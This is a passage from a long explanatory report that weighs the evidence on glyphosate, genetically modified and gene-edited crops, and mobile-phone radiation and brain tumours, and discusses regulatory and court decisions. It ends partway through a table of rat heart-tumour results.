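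Health Nerd objects that the increases were inconsistent and mostly appeared at 50 mg/kg. Each group contained about 50 rats of each sex, so for a rare tumour the result may depend on one or two animals. Another reason for caution is that in the early 2010s EPA stopped relying on the institute's leukaemia and lymphoma results for some chemical assessments, after outside pathologists questioned diagnoses in earlier studies and pointed to lung infections in the colony. Still, the study began exposure in the womb and tested commercial products, which older company studies generally did not do. An independent laboratory could settle much of the argument by repeating the leukaemia comparison with larger groups.

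EPA says it will judge the study's relevance and quality by the criteria it applies to any other, and may use it in its new assessment. The European Commission asked EFSA and ECHA for an evaluation.

### Birth weight in farm counties

Harms other than cancer are also in question. In 2025 the economists Emmett Reynier and Edward Rubin published a study of births in rural American counties. They compared counties whose soil and climate suited genetically modified crops with counties where such crops grew poorly, before and after the seeds arrived in 1996. Over two decades, US glyphosate use rose by more than 750 percent, mostly in the counties suited to the crops. Average birth weight and length of pregnancy fell in those counties relative to the others. The effect was twelve times as large on babies already expected to be among the lightest tenth as on those expected to be among the heaviest.

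This design avoids a problem of simpler comparisons, in which counties that spray heavily may always have been poorer or less healthy. It cannot show how much glyphosate any mother absorbed. Its estimate of glyphosate's effect also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those counties because of the new seeds, such as farm incomes or the use of other chemicals. The researchers checked for several such changes, but measuring glyphosate in pregnant women and then weighing their babies would provide better evidence. EPA's 2017 assessment found no developmental effects of concern, and its new assessment covers reproductive and developmental effects as well as cancer.

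### A retracted safety review

For years, people who thought glyphosate safe could cite a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017, court cases revealed internal Monsanto emails in which an employee suggested that company staff write a new paper for outside scientists to sign, and recalled that they had handled the 2000 review that way. The journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, retracted the review in November 2025. The editor cited doubts about who had written it, Monsanto's undisclosed role and possible payments to the authors. Center for Biological Diversity's *Journal Retracts Key Paper Claiming Glyphosate Not Linked to Cancer* (2025) adds that the review's cancer conclusions relied exclusively on unpublished Monsanto studies.

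EPA says the retraction does not affect its assessment, because the agency does not rely directly on review articles and has examined more than 6,000 individual studies. This is largely convincing, since a review contains no new experiments and withdrawing it removes no data. The paper mattered more to people without access to the company's files, including doctors, journalists and other scientists, who cited it hundreds of times as an independent opinion. The retraction does not solve the older problem that many of the cancer studies regulators use still come from the manufacturers.

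### Europe's renewal and the pending court cases

In July 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern, though it listed gaps in the data and a high long-term risk to wild mammals in about half of the proposed uses. EU governments did not reach the required majority for or against renewal, which left the decision to the European Commission. That November the Commission renewed the approval until December 2033, on conditions that included a ban on spraying crops to dry them out before harvest.

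The EU courts have not yet ruled on that renewal. Agir pour l'Environnement, a French campaign group and one of the claimants, reports in *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) that the General Court heard its case in April 2026 and had not ruled by 30 October. In a separate case, the General Court ruled on 19 November 2025 for Aurelia Stiftung, a German bee-protection charity, over an earlier one-year extension, which the Commission had granted in 2022 before the risk assessment was complete. According to the charity's *Glyphosat* (2026), the court held that such extensions cannot be automatic and that the Commission must check whether the manufacturers caused the delay. The Commission says the later ten-year approval has made a fresh review unnecessary, and the charity sued it again in September 2026 for failing to act.

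### The American review and the Supreme Court

Glyphosate has remained on sale in the United States throughout. *Withdrawal of the Glyphosate Interim Registration Review Decision* (Britton, 2022) recorded that EPA withdrew its entire 2020 interim decision in September 2022, after the Ninth Circuit struck down the health part. EPA maintains that the withdrawal does not prove its scientific findings wrong. In August 2026 the agency expected to finish a new health assessment by the end of the year, but a month later *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reported that the assessment was due in early 2027. According to *EPA and HHS Expand Scientific Review of Glyphosate* (Martin, 2026), the health department now contributes research under a September 2026 agreement, while EPA keeps the power to decide.

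Meanwhile, thousands of people with cancer had sued Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, for failing to warn them. One of them, John Durnell, won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury. On 25 June 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Supreme Court overturned the Missouri court's judgment by seven votes to two. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Court reasoned that federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Durnell's claim would have required Monsanto to add one. Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch.

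The Court decided who controls the label, not whether glyphosate causes cancer, and its reasoning would apply equally to a pesticide that does cause cancer. Maurin (2026), in *Trotz Sieg vor höchstem US-Gericht*, notes that plaintiffs can still pursue claims that do not depend on a missing warning. In November 2026 a judge approved a $7.25 billion settlement of Roundup cancer claims, according to Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026). Monsanto still denies any link to cancer.

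The ruling nevertheless limits how states can apply precaution. A warning costs far less than a ban, so a state might reasonably require one on weaker evidence. California tried this in 2017, when it listed glyphosate as a carcinogen based on IARC's grade alone, but federal courts blocked the warning because it would have forced companies to endorse a disputed claim. *Durnell* also prevents juries from using failure-to-warn claims to impose a lower standard of evidence for the label. EPA's standard therefore determines the label nationwide, and the agency can require a warning if its new assessment finds a cancer hazard.

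## Genetically modified crops: what three decades of use have shown

American farmers spray much of their glyphosate on crops genetically modified (GM) to survive it, so disputes about the weedkiller often become disputes about GM crops. But even if glyphosate were dangerous, that would not show that changing a plant's genes is dangerous. Farmers have grown GM crops commercially since the mid-1990s, so there is now a long record on the crops themselves. By 2023 they covered more than 200 million hectares, mostly in the Americas, according to *Genetically modified foods and human health* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

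A transgenic crop carries a gene from a species it could not cross with. Most transgenic crops have one or both of two traits. Bt crops carry genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make proteins that kill certain insects that eat them. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, so a farmer can spray the whole field. Glyphosate-tolerant soybeans, for example, have a bacterial version of the enzyme EPSP synthase that glyphosate does not block. Gene editing is newer, and its best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012 and cuts DNA at a chosen place (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU*, 2026). The cell repairs the cut and often leaves a small change, so the finished plant need not contain any foreign DNA. "Transgenic" and "gene-edited" refer to methods, while "Bt" and "herbicide-tolerant" refer to traits. Breeders can also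 produce herbicide tolerance without genetic engineering.

### Comparing a new crop with an old one

Toxicologists test pesticides at very high doses, but they cannot do the same with maize because a rat cannot eat a hundred times its normal diet. Regulators instead compare the modified crop with its closest unmodified relative and then assess any differences. The UN's food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, treats this comparison as only the first step in a safety assessment.

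The US National Academies' review *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) describes a soybean that Dow made tolerant to glyphosate and another herbicide, 2,4-D. Dow measured 62 components of the beans, and 16 differed significantly from those of the unmodified variety. Chance alone would produce about three such differences in 62 independent comparisons, so some were probably real. But the differences were small and within the range found in other soybeans, so Dow considered them biologically irrelevant. That is reasonable as long as people eat those other soybeans without harm, but a wide enough reference range will include almost any difference.

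A newly added protein is easier to test because toxicologists can purify it and give animals a large dose. Mice that received 576 milligrams of the Bt protein Cry1F per kilogram of body weight showed no signs of poisoning. The same dose for a 90 kg person would be about 52 grams of pure protein.

Unintended changes are harder to find, because nobody knows which substance to purify and test. Since 2013 the EU has required companies to feed the whole food to rats for 90 days. These tests are weak. The National Academies calculated from one typical study, with about ten female rats per group, that a rise in white blood cells would have to reach about 35 percent to be detected reliably. In another study, rats ate rice engineered to produce a kidney-bean protein known to be toxic, and after 90 days they showed no meaningful ill effects. Rats whose feed had more of the protein added did show effects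 on their organs. Either the rice contained too little of the protein to do harm or the test missed the harm.

Regulators therefore rely mainly on the comparison. EFSA's *Assessment of genetically modified maize Bt11 × MIR162 × MON 89034 × NK603* concerns a maize that combines four earlier modifications. The panel considered animal tests of the combination unnecessary because the comparison had shown nothing that needed follow-up and 90-day studies of the four single modifications had found no adverse effects.

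Conventional breeding can cause unintended changes too. In the 1980s Sweden banned the sale of a conventionally bred potato because it contained too much of the natural toxins called glycoalkaloids.

### A Brazil-nut soybean and StarLink maize

The clearest danger from a transferred gene is that it may introduce an allergen into a food that people with the allergy have no reason to avoid. In the 1990s a seed company put a Brazil-nut protein into soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Researchers knew which allergy to test for, so they mixed the new protein with blood serum from people allergic to Brazil nuts, and antibodies in the serum reacted to it. The company abandoned the soybean because it couldn't guarantee that the beans would stay out of human food.

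StarLink, a Bt maize from Aventis, was a harder case because its protein, Cry9C, broke down slowly in artificial stomach fluid, as some allergens do, although it had no known history of causing allergies. EPA allowed StarLink in animal feed but not in human food. In 2000 campaigners found traces of it in taco shells, and manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested blood from people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that Cry9C had caused them. The failure was in keeping StarLink separate from identical-looking maize, not in the science. EPA has since approved Bt crops only for food and feed together.

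Testing for unknown allergens is still imprecise. The artificial stomach fluid used in these tests is strongly acidic, but many people take medicines that reduce stomach acid. Children given such medicines were about 1.7 times as likely to be diagnosed with a food allergy as similar children who were not. A predecessor of the 2016 review had recommended checking for allergies after a crop goes on sale as well as before. Twelve years later, the National Academies found that nobody had taken steps towards this, partly because it is hard to trace an allergy to one protein in a mixed diet.

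### Disease on two continents

North Americans have eaten food from GM crops since 1996, while western Europeans have eaten very little. A National Academies committee used this difference as a rough natural experiment. If the food caused a lot of cancer, American rates should have started rising faster after 1996 and diverged from British ones. The committee found no such change in rates from 1975 to 2011. Breast cancer had become more common by similar amounts in North America and western Europe. Chronic kidney disease in the United States rose from about 12 to 14 percent of adults between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, then levelled off, and ageing, diabetes and high blood pressure could explain the rise.

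This comparison can rule out a large effect but not a small one. Suppose a cancer strikes 50 in every 100,000 Americans a year, and GM food raised that rate by 2 percent. The rate would rise only from 50 to 51, which a change in screening could easily hide, but in a population of 330 million that would mean about 3,300 extra cases a year. A cancer that takes thirty years to develop would not have appeared by 2011. The committee acknowledged this delay and the possibility that some other change had pushed the rates down.

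Two other kinds of evidence make a large harm unlikely. American farmers switched their livestock almost entirely to GM feed, and records that began in 1983 show no decline in the animals' health or growth, although farmers slaughter most of them young. People eat much of the GM maize and soybean harvest as refined oil or sugar, which contains almost none of the plant's protein.

Newer reviews add little. Kim's team compared disease rates in about 30 countries before and after each government authorised GM food, and found no consistent pattern. But authorisation dates don't show how much GM food people ate, and the paper lists India both as a country that has not approved GM cultivation and as the world's fourth-largest grower of GM crops. *Genetically Modified Plants in Agriculture*, a 2026 review, describes the direct health risks as negligible, but most of the feeding studies it covers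 lasted 26 to 90 days. *Comprehensive risk assessment revealed some physiological indicators responding to various GM-crop consumption*, which pooled 24 years of animal experiments, also found mostly 90-day tests and called for longer ones.

### Séralini's rats and the two-year repeat

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published the results of a two-year test, along with photographs of rats with very large tumours. The rats had eaten NK603, a glyphosate-tolerant maize, or drunk water containing Roundup. The team reported that treated rats, especially females, developed more tumours and died earlier than untreated ones. *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* describes the design. The researchers divided 200 rats into ten groups, each with ten males and ten females:

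- one group ate ordinary maize and served as the control;
- three ate NK603 as 11, 22 or 33 percent of their diet;
- three ate the same proportions of NK603 that had been sprayed with Roundup;
- three drank Roundup at different concentrations.

Monsanto's own study of NK603 had lasted only 90 days, so a longer test was reasonable. But Séralini used Sprague-Dawley rats, which often develop breast tumours without any exposure. If half of all females of this strain would get one within two years, a group of ten would have eight or more cases about 5 percent of the time by chance alone. With nine treated groups, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one would have that many, even if the treatments do nothing. With 50 females per group, the chance that any of the nine would reach 80 percent is about 1 in 10,000.

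The journal, *Food and Chemical Toxicology*, retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. Another journal republished it in 2014 as *Long-term toxicity of a Roundup herbicide and a Roundup-tolerant genetically modified maize*. In that version, Séralini's team explained that they had planned a general toxicity study, not a cancer study, and so had no reason to use 50 rats per group. The team thereby defended the blood tests but also conceded that the experiment was not designed to settle whether the maize causes tumours.

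The European Commission then paid for a larger experiment. In *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019) fed rats a diet containing 11 or 33 percent NK603 maize, grown with or without Roundup, for two years. They followed the international guideline for cancer studies, which requires at least 50 animals of each sex per group, and chose Wistar Han rats, which develop fewer spontaneous tumours. They found no adverse effects from the maize. Researchers in a sister project had fed rats MON810, a Bt maize, for a year and also found no adverse effects.

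Steinberg's experiment used a different strain of rat from Séralini's and did not test Roundup in drinking water, so it provides little evidence about Séralini's results for the herbicide alone. The team also found traces of GM material in the control maize, though probably too little to hide an effect of a diet that was one-third NK603. Steinberg's larger study is still much better evidence than Séralini's on whether this maize causes tumours.

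### Harvests and sprays

In 2014 the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies of GM soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, growers of GM crops harvested 22 percent more, used 37 percent less pesticide by quantity and earned 68 percent more profit. The two main traits differed considerably:

| Trait | Change in yield | Change in pesticide quantity |
|---|---|---|
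| Insect resistance | About +25% | About −42% |
| Herbicide tolerance | About +9% | No clear change |

Yield gains were also about 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where farmers often lose more of their crop to insects. In the United States, where farmers already controlled most pests, the National Academies found no evidence that national yields grew faster with the switch to GM seed.

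The averages may somewhat overstate the crops' benefits, because farmers who adopt a new seed early tend to be more skilled or better off than their neighbours, and not every study corrected for this. The weight of pesticide is also a poor measure of harm, since some chemicals are far more toxic per kilogram than others. Even so, a large fall in insecticide spraying is a real benefit, particularly for workers who spray by hand, and a country that banned Bt crops would forgo it.

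### Resistant insects and weeds

When every plant in a field is poisonous to insects, only resistant ones survive to breed. Regulators therefore ask farmers to plant a refuge of ordinary crop nearby. Suppose an insect needs two copies of a rare version of a gene to survive on Bt maize, and one in a thousand copies of the gene is that version. About one insect in a million then has two. If it mates with one of the many susceptible insects from the refuge, their offspring get a single copy and die on the Bt crop.

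Refuges work only if farmers plant them and the resistance gene behaves as assumed. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues counted three cases by 2005, and 26 by 2020, in which resistance had weakened a Bt crop in the field. In India, where few farmers planted refuges, the pink bollworm became resistant to Bt cotton. In the United States, growers combined Bt cotton with refuges and later with releases of sterile moths. The government declared the same pest eradicated from the country's cotton in 2018.

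Weeds similarly adapted to glyphosate as farmers relied on it year after year, and more than 50 species now have resistant populations somewhere in the world. Seed companies responded with crops that tolerate a second herbicide, such as Dow's soybean, so farmers returned to older chemicals that glyphosate was supposed to replace. Resistance was a foreseeable result of using one herbicide on a huge area, and it would have arisen whether or not breeders had used genetic modification to make the crops tolerant.

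### The monarch butterfly

In May 1999, John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that they had dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from Bt maize and fed them to monarch caterpillars, which eat only milkweed. After four days, 44 percent of these caterpillars were dead, while all those given leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen survived. The experiment showed that Bt pollen could harm the caterpillars, but not how much of it they encounter outdoors.

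Several teams spent the next two summers measuring that. They found that the pollen of most Bt varieties was much less toxic than that of one called Bt176, which companies soon withdrew, and that few caterpillars fed in maize fields while the plants shed pollen. In 2004 Galen Dively and colleagues tested exposure throughout the caterpillars' development. About 24 percent fewer reached adulthood, but only about 2.4 percent of the monarch population would be exposed in this way, so the estimated loss was

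0.024 × 0.24 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent of the population

The alarm led to research that answered the question within a few years, which is how a provisional precaution is supposed to work. But another GM trait, glyphosate tolerance, may have done monarchs more harm, because it allowed farmers to kill the milkweed growing between crop rows. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that the American Midwest lost 58 percent of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010. Biologists still disagree about how much of the monarch's decline the milkweed loss explains, since the butterflies also face bad weather and habitat loss on their migration to Mexico.

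A British experiment in the early 2000s showed the same mechanism more directly. Researchers split about 200 fields between herbicide-tolerant and ordinary varieties. The halves planted with tolerant beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds, bees and butterflies than the ordinary halves, because the new spraying regime killed more of the plants that insects feed on. Tolerant maize had more weeds and more of some insects, because farmers sprayed the ordinary maize with the harsh herbicide atrazine. A 2024 review in *Science* by Frederik Noack and colleagues also found that the environmental benefits and harms varied with the trait and the place.

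### Europe's halt and the WTO ruling

European law regulates GM crops according to how they are made. A 2001 directive requires approval for each organism whose genes have been altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination, but it exempts the older method of random mutagenesis. Canada instead assesses any plant with a novel trait, however it was made.

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops. Several governments had announced they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled largely in their favour, finding that the general halt had caused "undue delay" in approvals. The panel also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. WTO rules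 allow provisional bans when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the EU's own scientific committees had assessed these crops.

The panel objected to the delay and to bans without a supporting risk assessment, so a government that wants to be cautious under WTO rules has to assess the risk and reach a decision. The panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe or whether the precautionary principle is part of general international law.

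### Gene editing: from the 2018 judgment to the 2026 regulation

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants produced by newer kinds of mutagenesis, including gene editing, fall under the 2001 directive. It reasoned that the newer techniques might carry risks like those of transgenesis, and that only methods with a long safety record deserved the directive's exemption. A plant with one deliberate mutation therefore needed full approval, while plants with thousands of random mutations from older methods remained exempt.

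The EU has now changed its law on gene-edited plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which received Parliament's final approval on 17 June 2026, covers plants edited without adding genes from species they could not cross with. Transgenic crops stay under the existing GMO rules. According to the European Commission, the regulation has been in force since 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants also remain subject to those rules.

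**Category 1** covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Developers may insert or replace up to 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, at each site, or delete any number. They may make at most three such changes in the protein-coding part of a gene, and 20 in total per copy of the genome. They may also add longer stretches of DNA if these come from plants that breeders could have crossed with the original and do not disrupt the plant's own genes. Once the authorities confirm that a plant meets the criteria, it is exempt from GMO law. Seed bags must carry a label, but food does not have to.

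**Category 2** covers all other plants under the regulation. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and food labelling, although regulators can ask for less data when the change is simple. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that member states may ban their cultivation and that organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

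However small the edit, a plant falls into category 2 if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance. Lawmakers reasoned that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique", and that insecticidal plants may harm pollinators.

Both sides appeal to precaution. The regulation promises a "precautionary and science-based approach" in its preamble, and its supporters argue that an edited plant carries about the same risk as an equivalent conventional one. The German information site transGEN, in *„Blind gegenüber potenziellen Risiken von NGT-Pflanzen.“ Die Politisierung des Vorsorgeprinzips*, calls opponents' fears scientifically unfounded. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that the farmers' organisations Copa and Cogeca expect a new generation of crop varieties.

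Opponents reply that lawmakers have removed the precaution by ending risk assessment for category 1 plants. Friends of the Earth Europe, in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), complained that the plants would escape all safety checks, tracing and labelling. That is an exaggeration, because seed labels and a public register remain, and governments can use emergency powers under general food law. But nobody has to test a category 1 plant for harm before release unless other rules require it, for instance because its composition has changed so much that it counts as a novel food.

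GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports two court cases filed against the regulation by September 2026. According to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, the breeders and their allies argue that the equivalence criteria are scientifically wrong and that the law violates the precautionary principle. The first argument has some force. Changing one nucleotide can disable a gene that keeps a natural toxin low, while deleting a long stretch of DNA may do nothing, so counting changes does not measure danger. The criteria do show whether breeding could have produced a similar plant, which justifies treating edited and bred plants alike but does not justify calling either safe.

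### Does "genetically modified" pick out a danger?

A harm condition should separate things that might do serious damage from things that probably won't. Hansson's test of alternative causes is one way to check whether "genetically modified" does this. The test is whether each harm is more plausible with genetic modification than without it.

| Plant | EU treatment from July 2028 | Main plausible harm |
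|---|---|---|
| Soybean made herbicide-tolerant with a bacterial gene | Full GMO rules | Resistant weeds, loss of wild plants |
| Oilseed rape made herbicide-tolerant by gene editing | Category 2 | The same |
| Sunflower made herbicide-tolerant with a mutation-causing chemical | Exempt from GMO rules | The same |
| Soybean with a Brazil-nut protein | Full GMO rules | Allergic reactions |

The first three plants pose much the same danger to weeds and butterflies, yet EU law treats them in three different ways. The trait causes the problem, and the new regulation reflects this, but only for edited plants. A farmer can still grow the sunflower without GMO authorisation. If lawmakers want to prevent heavy spraying and the loss of wild plants, they should regulate herbicide tolerance directly.

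The fourth plant gives the category some support. Breeders could not have crossed a Brazil nut with a soybean, so transferring genes between distant species creates a route for allergens that ordinary breeding lacks. An earlier report by the US academies, from 2002, concluded that genetic engineering creates no new categories of risk, but that particular traits can pose unique ones. That conclusion is consistent with checking every newly transferred protein for toxicity and allergy, but it does not support the same suspicion of a plant in which gene editing has only deleted a few nucleotides. New allergens can also arrive without engineering, as when kiwi fruit brought a new food allergy to countries that began importing it in the twentieth century.

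Defenders of process-based rules can answer that regulators know how a crop was made before anyone knows its harms, so the method is a convenient signal for a closer look. Taleb and his co-authors go further and treat transferred genes as a possible cause of ruin. Using the method as a signal is defensible for transgenic plants, because an extra check is a small burden compared with a hidden allergen in a staple food. But that signal belongs to the knowledge condition. To justify a ban, a regulator would still have to name a harm, such as allergic reactions to a protein or spread beyond the field, and explain why this particular crop might cause it.

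## Mobile-phone radiation: human studies, animal studies and cheap precautions

Critics of a GM crop can name a harm and explain how the crop might cause it, such as a transferred protein triggering an allergy. The harm people fear most from mobile phones is a brain tumour, but no one has established how a phone could cause one. The only known way phone signals affect the body is by warming it, and a phone warms the head too little to injure it. Researchers have nevertheless looked for tumours in more than a million people and several thousand rats.

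### Photons, heat and exposure limits

Radio waves, like light and X-rays, deliver energy in packets called photons. The energy of a photon is its frequency multiplied by Planck's constant. At 2 gigahertz, a typical phone frequency, that is

4.14 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 2 × 10⁹ ≈ 0.000008 electronvolts

Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts, over 400,000 times the energy of a photon from a mobile phone. X-rays can damage DNA by knocking out electrons, a process called ionisation, which takes about 10 electronvolts. Even the random jostling of molecules at body temperature involves about 0.027 electronvolts, some 3,000 times the phone photon's energy. Raising a phone's power produces more photons but doesn't increase the energy of each one, so it can't make the phone ionise anything.

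This rules out direct damage to DNA but not every effect. Asbestos and alcohol cause cancer without ionising anything. Many photons together form an electric field, which pushes molecules back and forth and heats the tissue, as in a microwave oven. Anyone proposing a non-thermal mechanism would have to explain how a weak field leaves a lasting change in a cell despite the much stronger random motion of the cell's molecules, and why a hot bath does not cause the same change. The mechanism should also predict the frequencies at which the effect occurs.

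Migrating blackcaps seem to sense the Earth's magnetic field through pairs of electrons in a protein in the eye. Weak radio noise at 75 to 85 megahertz disoriented them. The theory predicted that this effect would vanish above roughly 120 megahertz, and at 140 megahertz the birds oriented normally. Phones transmit at several hundred megahertz or more, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect a risk from them.

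Scientists who suspect that phones cause harm more often propose oxidative stress as the mechanism. In *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*, Lin cites a bibliography of 367 papers on the subject, 89 percent of which reported significant effects. Such a count means little without a check on the quality of the papers. *Physiological and health-related effects of 5G-relevant radiofrequency fields*, a review of 107 experiments at 5G frequencies, rated only 11 of them as having a low risk of bias, and the weaker experiments were more likely to find an effect.

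Exposure limits are therefore based on heating. Their main measure is the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), whose guidelines many countries follow, takes 4 watts per kilogram (W/kg) over the whole body as the level at which harmful warming might begin. It divides this by 10 for workers and by 50 for the public:

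4 W/kg ÷ 50 = 0.08 W/kg

A resting adult produces more than 1 W/kg of body heat, and exposure at the public limit adds less than a tenth to that. Because a phone heats mainly one side of the head, there are separate local limits, such as 2 W/kg averaged over any 10 grams of tissue in Europe. The method for setting these limits resembles the one for pesticides and has the same weakness. If the signals cause harm other than by heating, a limit of one fiftieth of the heating threshold may not be safe.

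### Interphone and the patients' memories

Interphone, the best-known case-control study of phones and brain tumours, covered 13 countries and published its main results in 2010. Researchers interviewed 2,708 people with glioma, the most common kind of malignant brain tumour, and matched them with people who had no brain tumour. Regular users, who had made at least one call a week for six months, had 0.81 times the odds of glioma that other people had (95 percent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.94). But the tenth of users with the most call time had 1.40 times the odds (1.03 to 1.89). They had spent at least 1,640 hours on calls, or about 27 minutes a day over ten years. Across the nine groups with less call time, the odds showed no upward trend.

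Few people think that phones prevent brain tumours, so the figure of 0.81 suggests a bias. Only about half of the people invited as controls took part, and those who refused were less likely to use a phone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 healthy people are users, and that 60 percent of the users but only 45 percent of the non-users agree to an interview. The researchers then interview 360 users and 180 non-users, a ratio of 2 instead of the true 1.5. If all the patients take part and their ratio is also 1.5, the odds ratio is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and phones appear protective.

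Recall bias could have produced the odds ratio of 1.40, because only a few in every hundred patients would have had to overestimate their calls enough to be placed in the group with the heaviest phone use. Some participants reported more than five hours of calls a day. When researchers compared reports with network records, they found that patients overestimated their earlier calls more than their recent ones, while controls did not.

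However, the two biases work in opposite directions. If reluctant controls lowered all of Interphone's results, the true figure for heavy users could be above 1.40. One of the study's analyses compared heavy users with the lightest users instead of non-users and found an odds ratio of 1.82. That higher figure is a good reason not to dismiss the result, although faulty memories would affect this comparison too.

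The Swedish oncologist Lennart Hardell and colleagues found larger effects. Their 2015 pooled analysis of 1,498 glioma patients gave an odds ratio of 1.3 (1.1 to 1.6) for mobile-phone users and 3.0 (1.7 to 5.2) for people who had used one for more than 25 years. Almost nine in ten of those invited took part, which leaves less room for selection bias. But the patients filled in questionnaires about their phone use after learning they had a brain tumour.

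MOBI-Kids, a study of people aged 10 to 24 in 14 countries, compared 899 brain tumour patients with 1,910 controls who had been in hospital with suspected appendicitis. It found no increase in risk with more years of phone use or more call time. Many of its odds ratios were below 1, so this study was probably biased too.

### Studies that began before the tumours

Three large cohort studies avoid recall bias.

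| Cohort | People | Relative risk (95% interval) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish subscribers, 2011 | 358,403 | Tumours of the brain and nervous system in men after 13 years or more: 1.03 (0.83–1.27) | Subscriptions, not calls; business users counted as non-subscribers |
| UK Million Women Study, 2022 | 776,156 | Brain tumours, users against non-users: 0.97 (0.90–1.04) | Few heavy users |
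| COSMOS, five European countries, 2024 | 264,574 | Glioma, heaviest tenth against lightest half: 1.07 (0.62–1.86) | Only 149 gliomas |

Each weakness makes it easier to miss a harm. The Danish study, for example, put some of Denmark's heaviest early users in the comparison group because they had company phones. In the British study only 18 percent of users talked for half an hour or more a week.

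COSMOS was designed to do better on both counts, and its researchers used operators' records to correct what people reported. Its confidence interval for heavy users still includes Interphone's 1.40. A second analysis, which used everyone's call time, found a relative risk of 1.00 for each additional 100 hours (0.98 to 1.02). Compounded over 1,640 hours, the upper limit gives about 1.4, so Interphone's figure is at the edge of the range consistent with COSMOS, and Hardell's figure for long-term users is well above it.

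The World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned a group led by Ken Karipidis to review all such studies. In 2024 the group pooled the evidence from 63 papers and found a relative risk of glioma of 1.01 (0.89 to 1.13) for mobile-phone users. The risk did not rise with years of use, hours of calls or number of calls. The group rated this as moderate-certainty evidence that phones do not cause the main brain tumours. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2025) covers cancers for which there is less evidence.

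Opponents responded in *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) that these reviews give no assurance that the radiation is safe. Strictly speaking, no set of studies can provide that assurance, and the pooled interval does allow for an increase in glioma of up to 13 percent. In most rich countries about 6 people in 100,000 develop a glioma each year, so a 13 percent rise would mean less than one extra case a year per 100,000 users.

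### What cancer registries should show

If phones cause brain tumours, the disease should have become more common as phones spread. When a share p of the population has a relative risk RR, the number of cases rises by

p × (RR − 1)

Suppose 80 percent of people use phones. If all of them had Hardell's relative risk of 1.3, gliomas would increase by 24 percent, which would almost certainly show up in cancer registry data. If only the tenth of the population who use phones most had Interphone's relative risk of 1.40, the increase would be 4 percent, and better brain scans could easily produce or hide a change of that size.

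In a more detailed comparison in 2012, Mark Little and colleagues calculated what the glioma rate in the United States should have been by 2008 if Hardell's results were right, allowing for the years a tumour takes to appear. The predicted rate was at least 40 percent above the actual one, whereas Interphone's results were compatible with the actual rate. Pappas reports in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* that brain cancer has not become more common in Australia either, over two decades of rapidly growing wireless use.

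England seems to be an exception, since cases of glioblastoma, the deadliest glioma, more than doubled there between 1995 and 2015. Much of the rise probably reflects better scans and changed classification, because diagnoses of gliomas of lower grade or unspecified type fell over the same period. Registry data can't rule out tumours caused by phones that take forty years to develop, but they do count against Hardell's findings of raised risks after much shorter periods.

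### Heart tumours in male rats

In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program (NTP) reported the largest animal experiment on phone signals. It exposed rats from before birth until the age of two, for about nine hours a day in ten-minute bursts. Groups of 90 males and 90 females received whole-body exposure of 1.5, 3 or 6 W/kg from either a GSM or a CDMA signal. The NTP found "clear evidence" that the exposure caused malignant schwannomas, tumours of the cells that sheathe nerves, in the hearts of male rats. The evidence for gliomas was weaker, and neither female rats nor mice had a clear increase in these tumours.

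The same year, Italy's Ramazzini Institute, which later ran the disputed glyphosate experiment, published a study of more than 2,400 rats. It exposed them to signals like those from a phone mast until they died naturally. The table also includes a Japanese experiment from 2026.

| Male rats with heart schwannomas | Unexposed | Lowest dose | Middle dose | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP, CDMA signal (1.5, 3 and 6 W/kg) | 0 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
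| NTP, GSM signal (same doses, same controls) | 0 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 1 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
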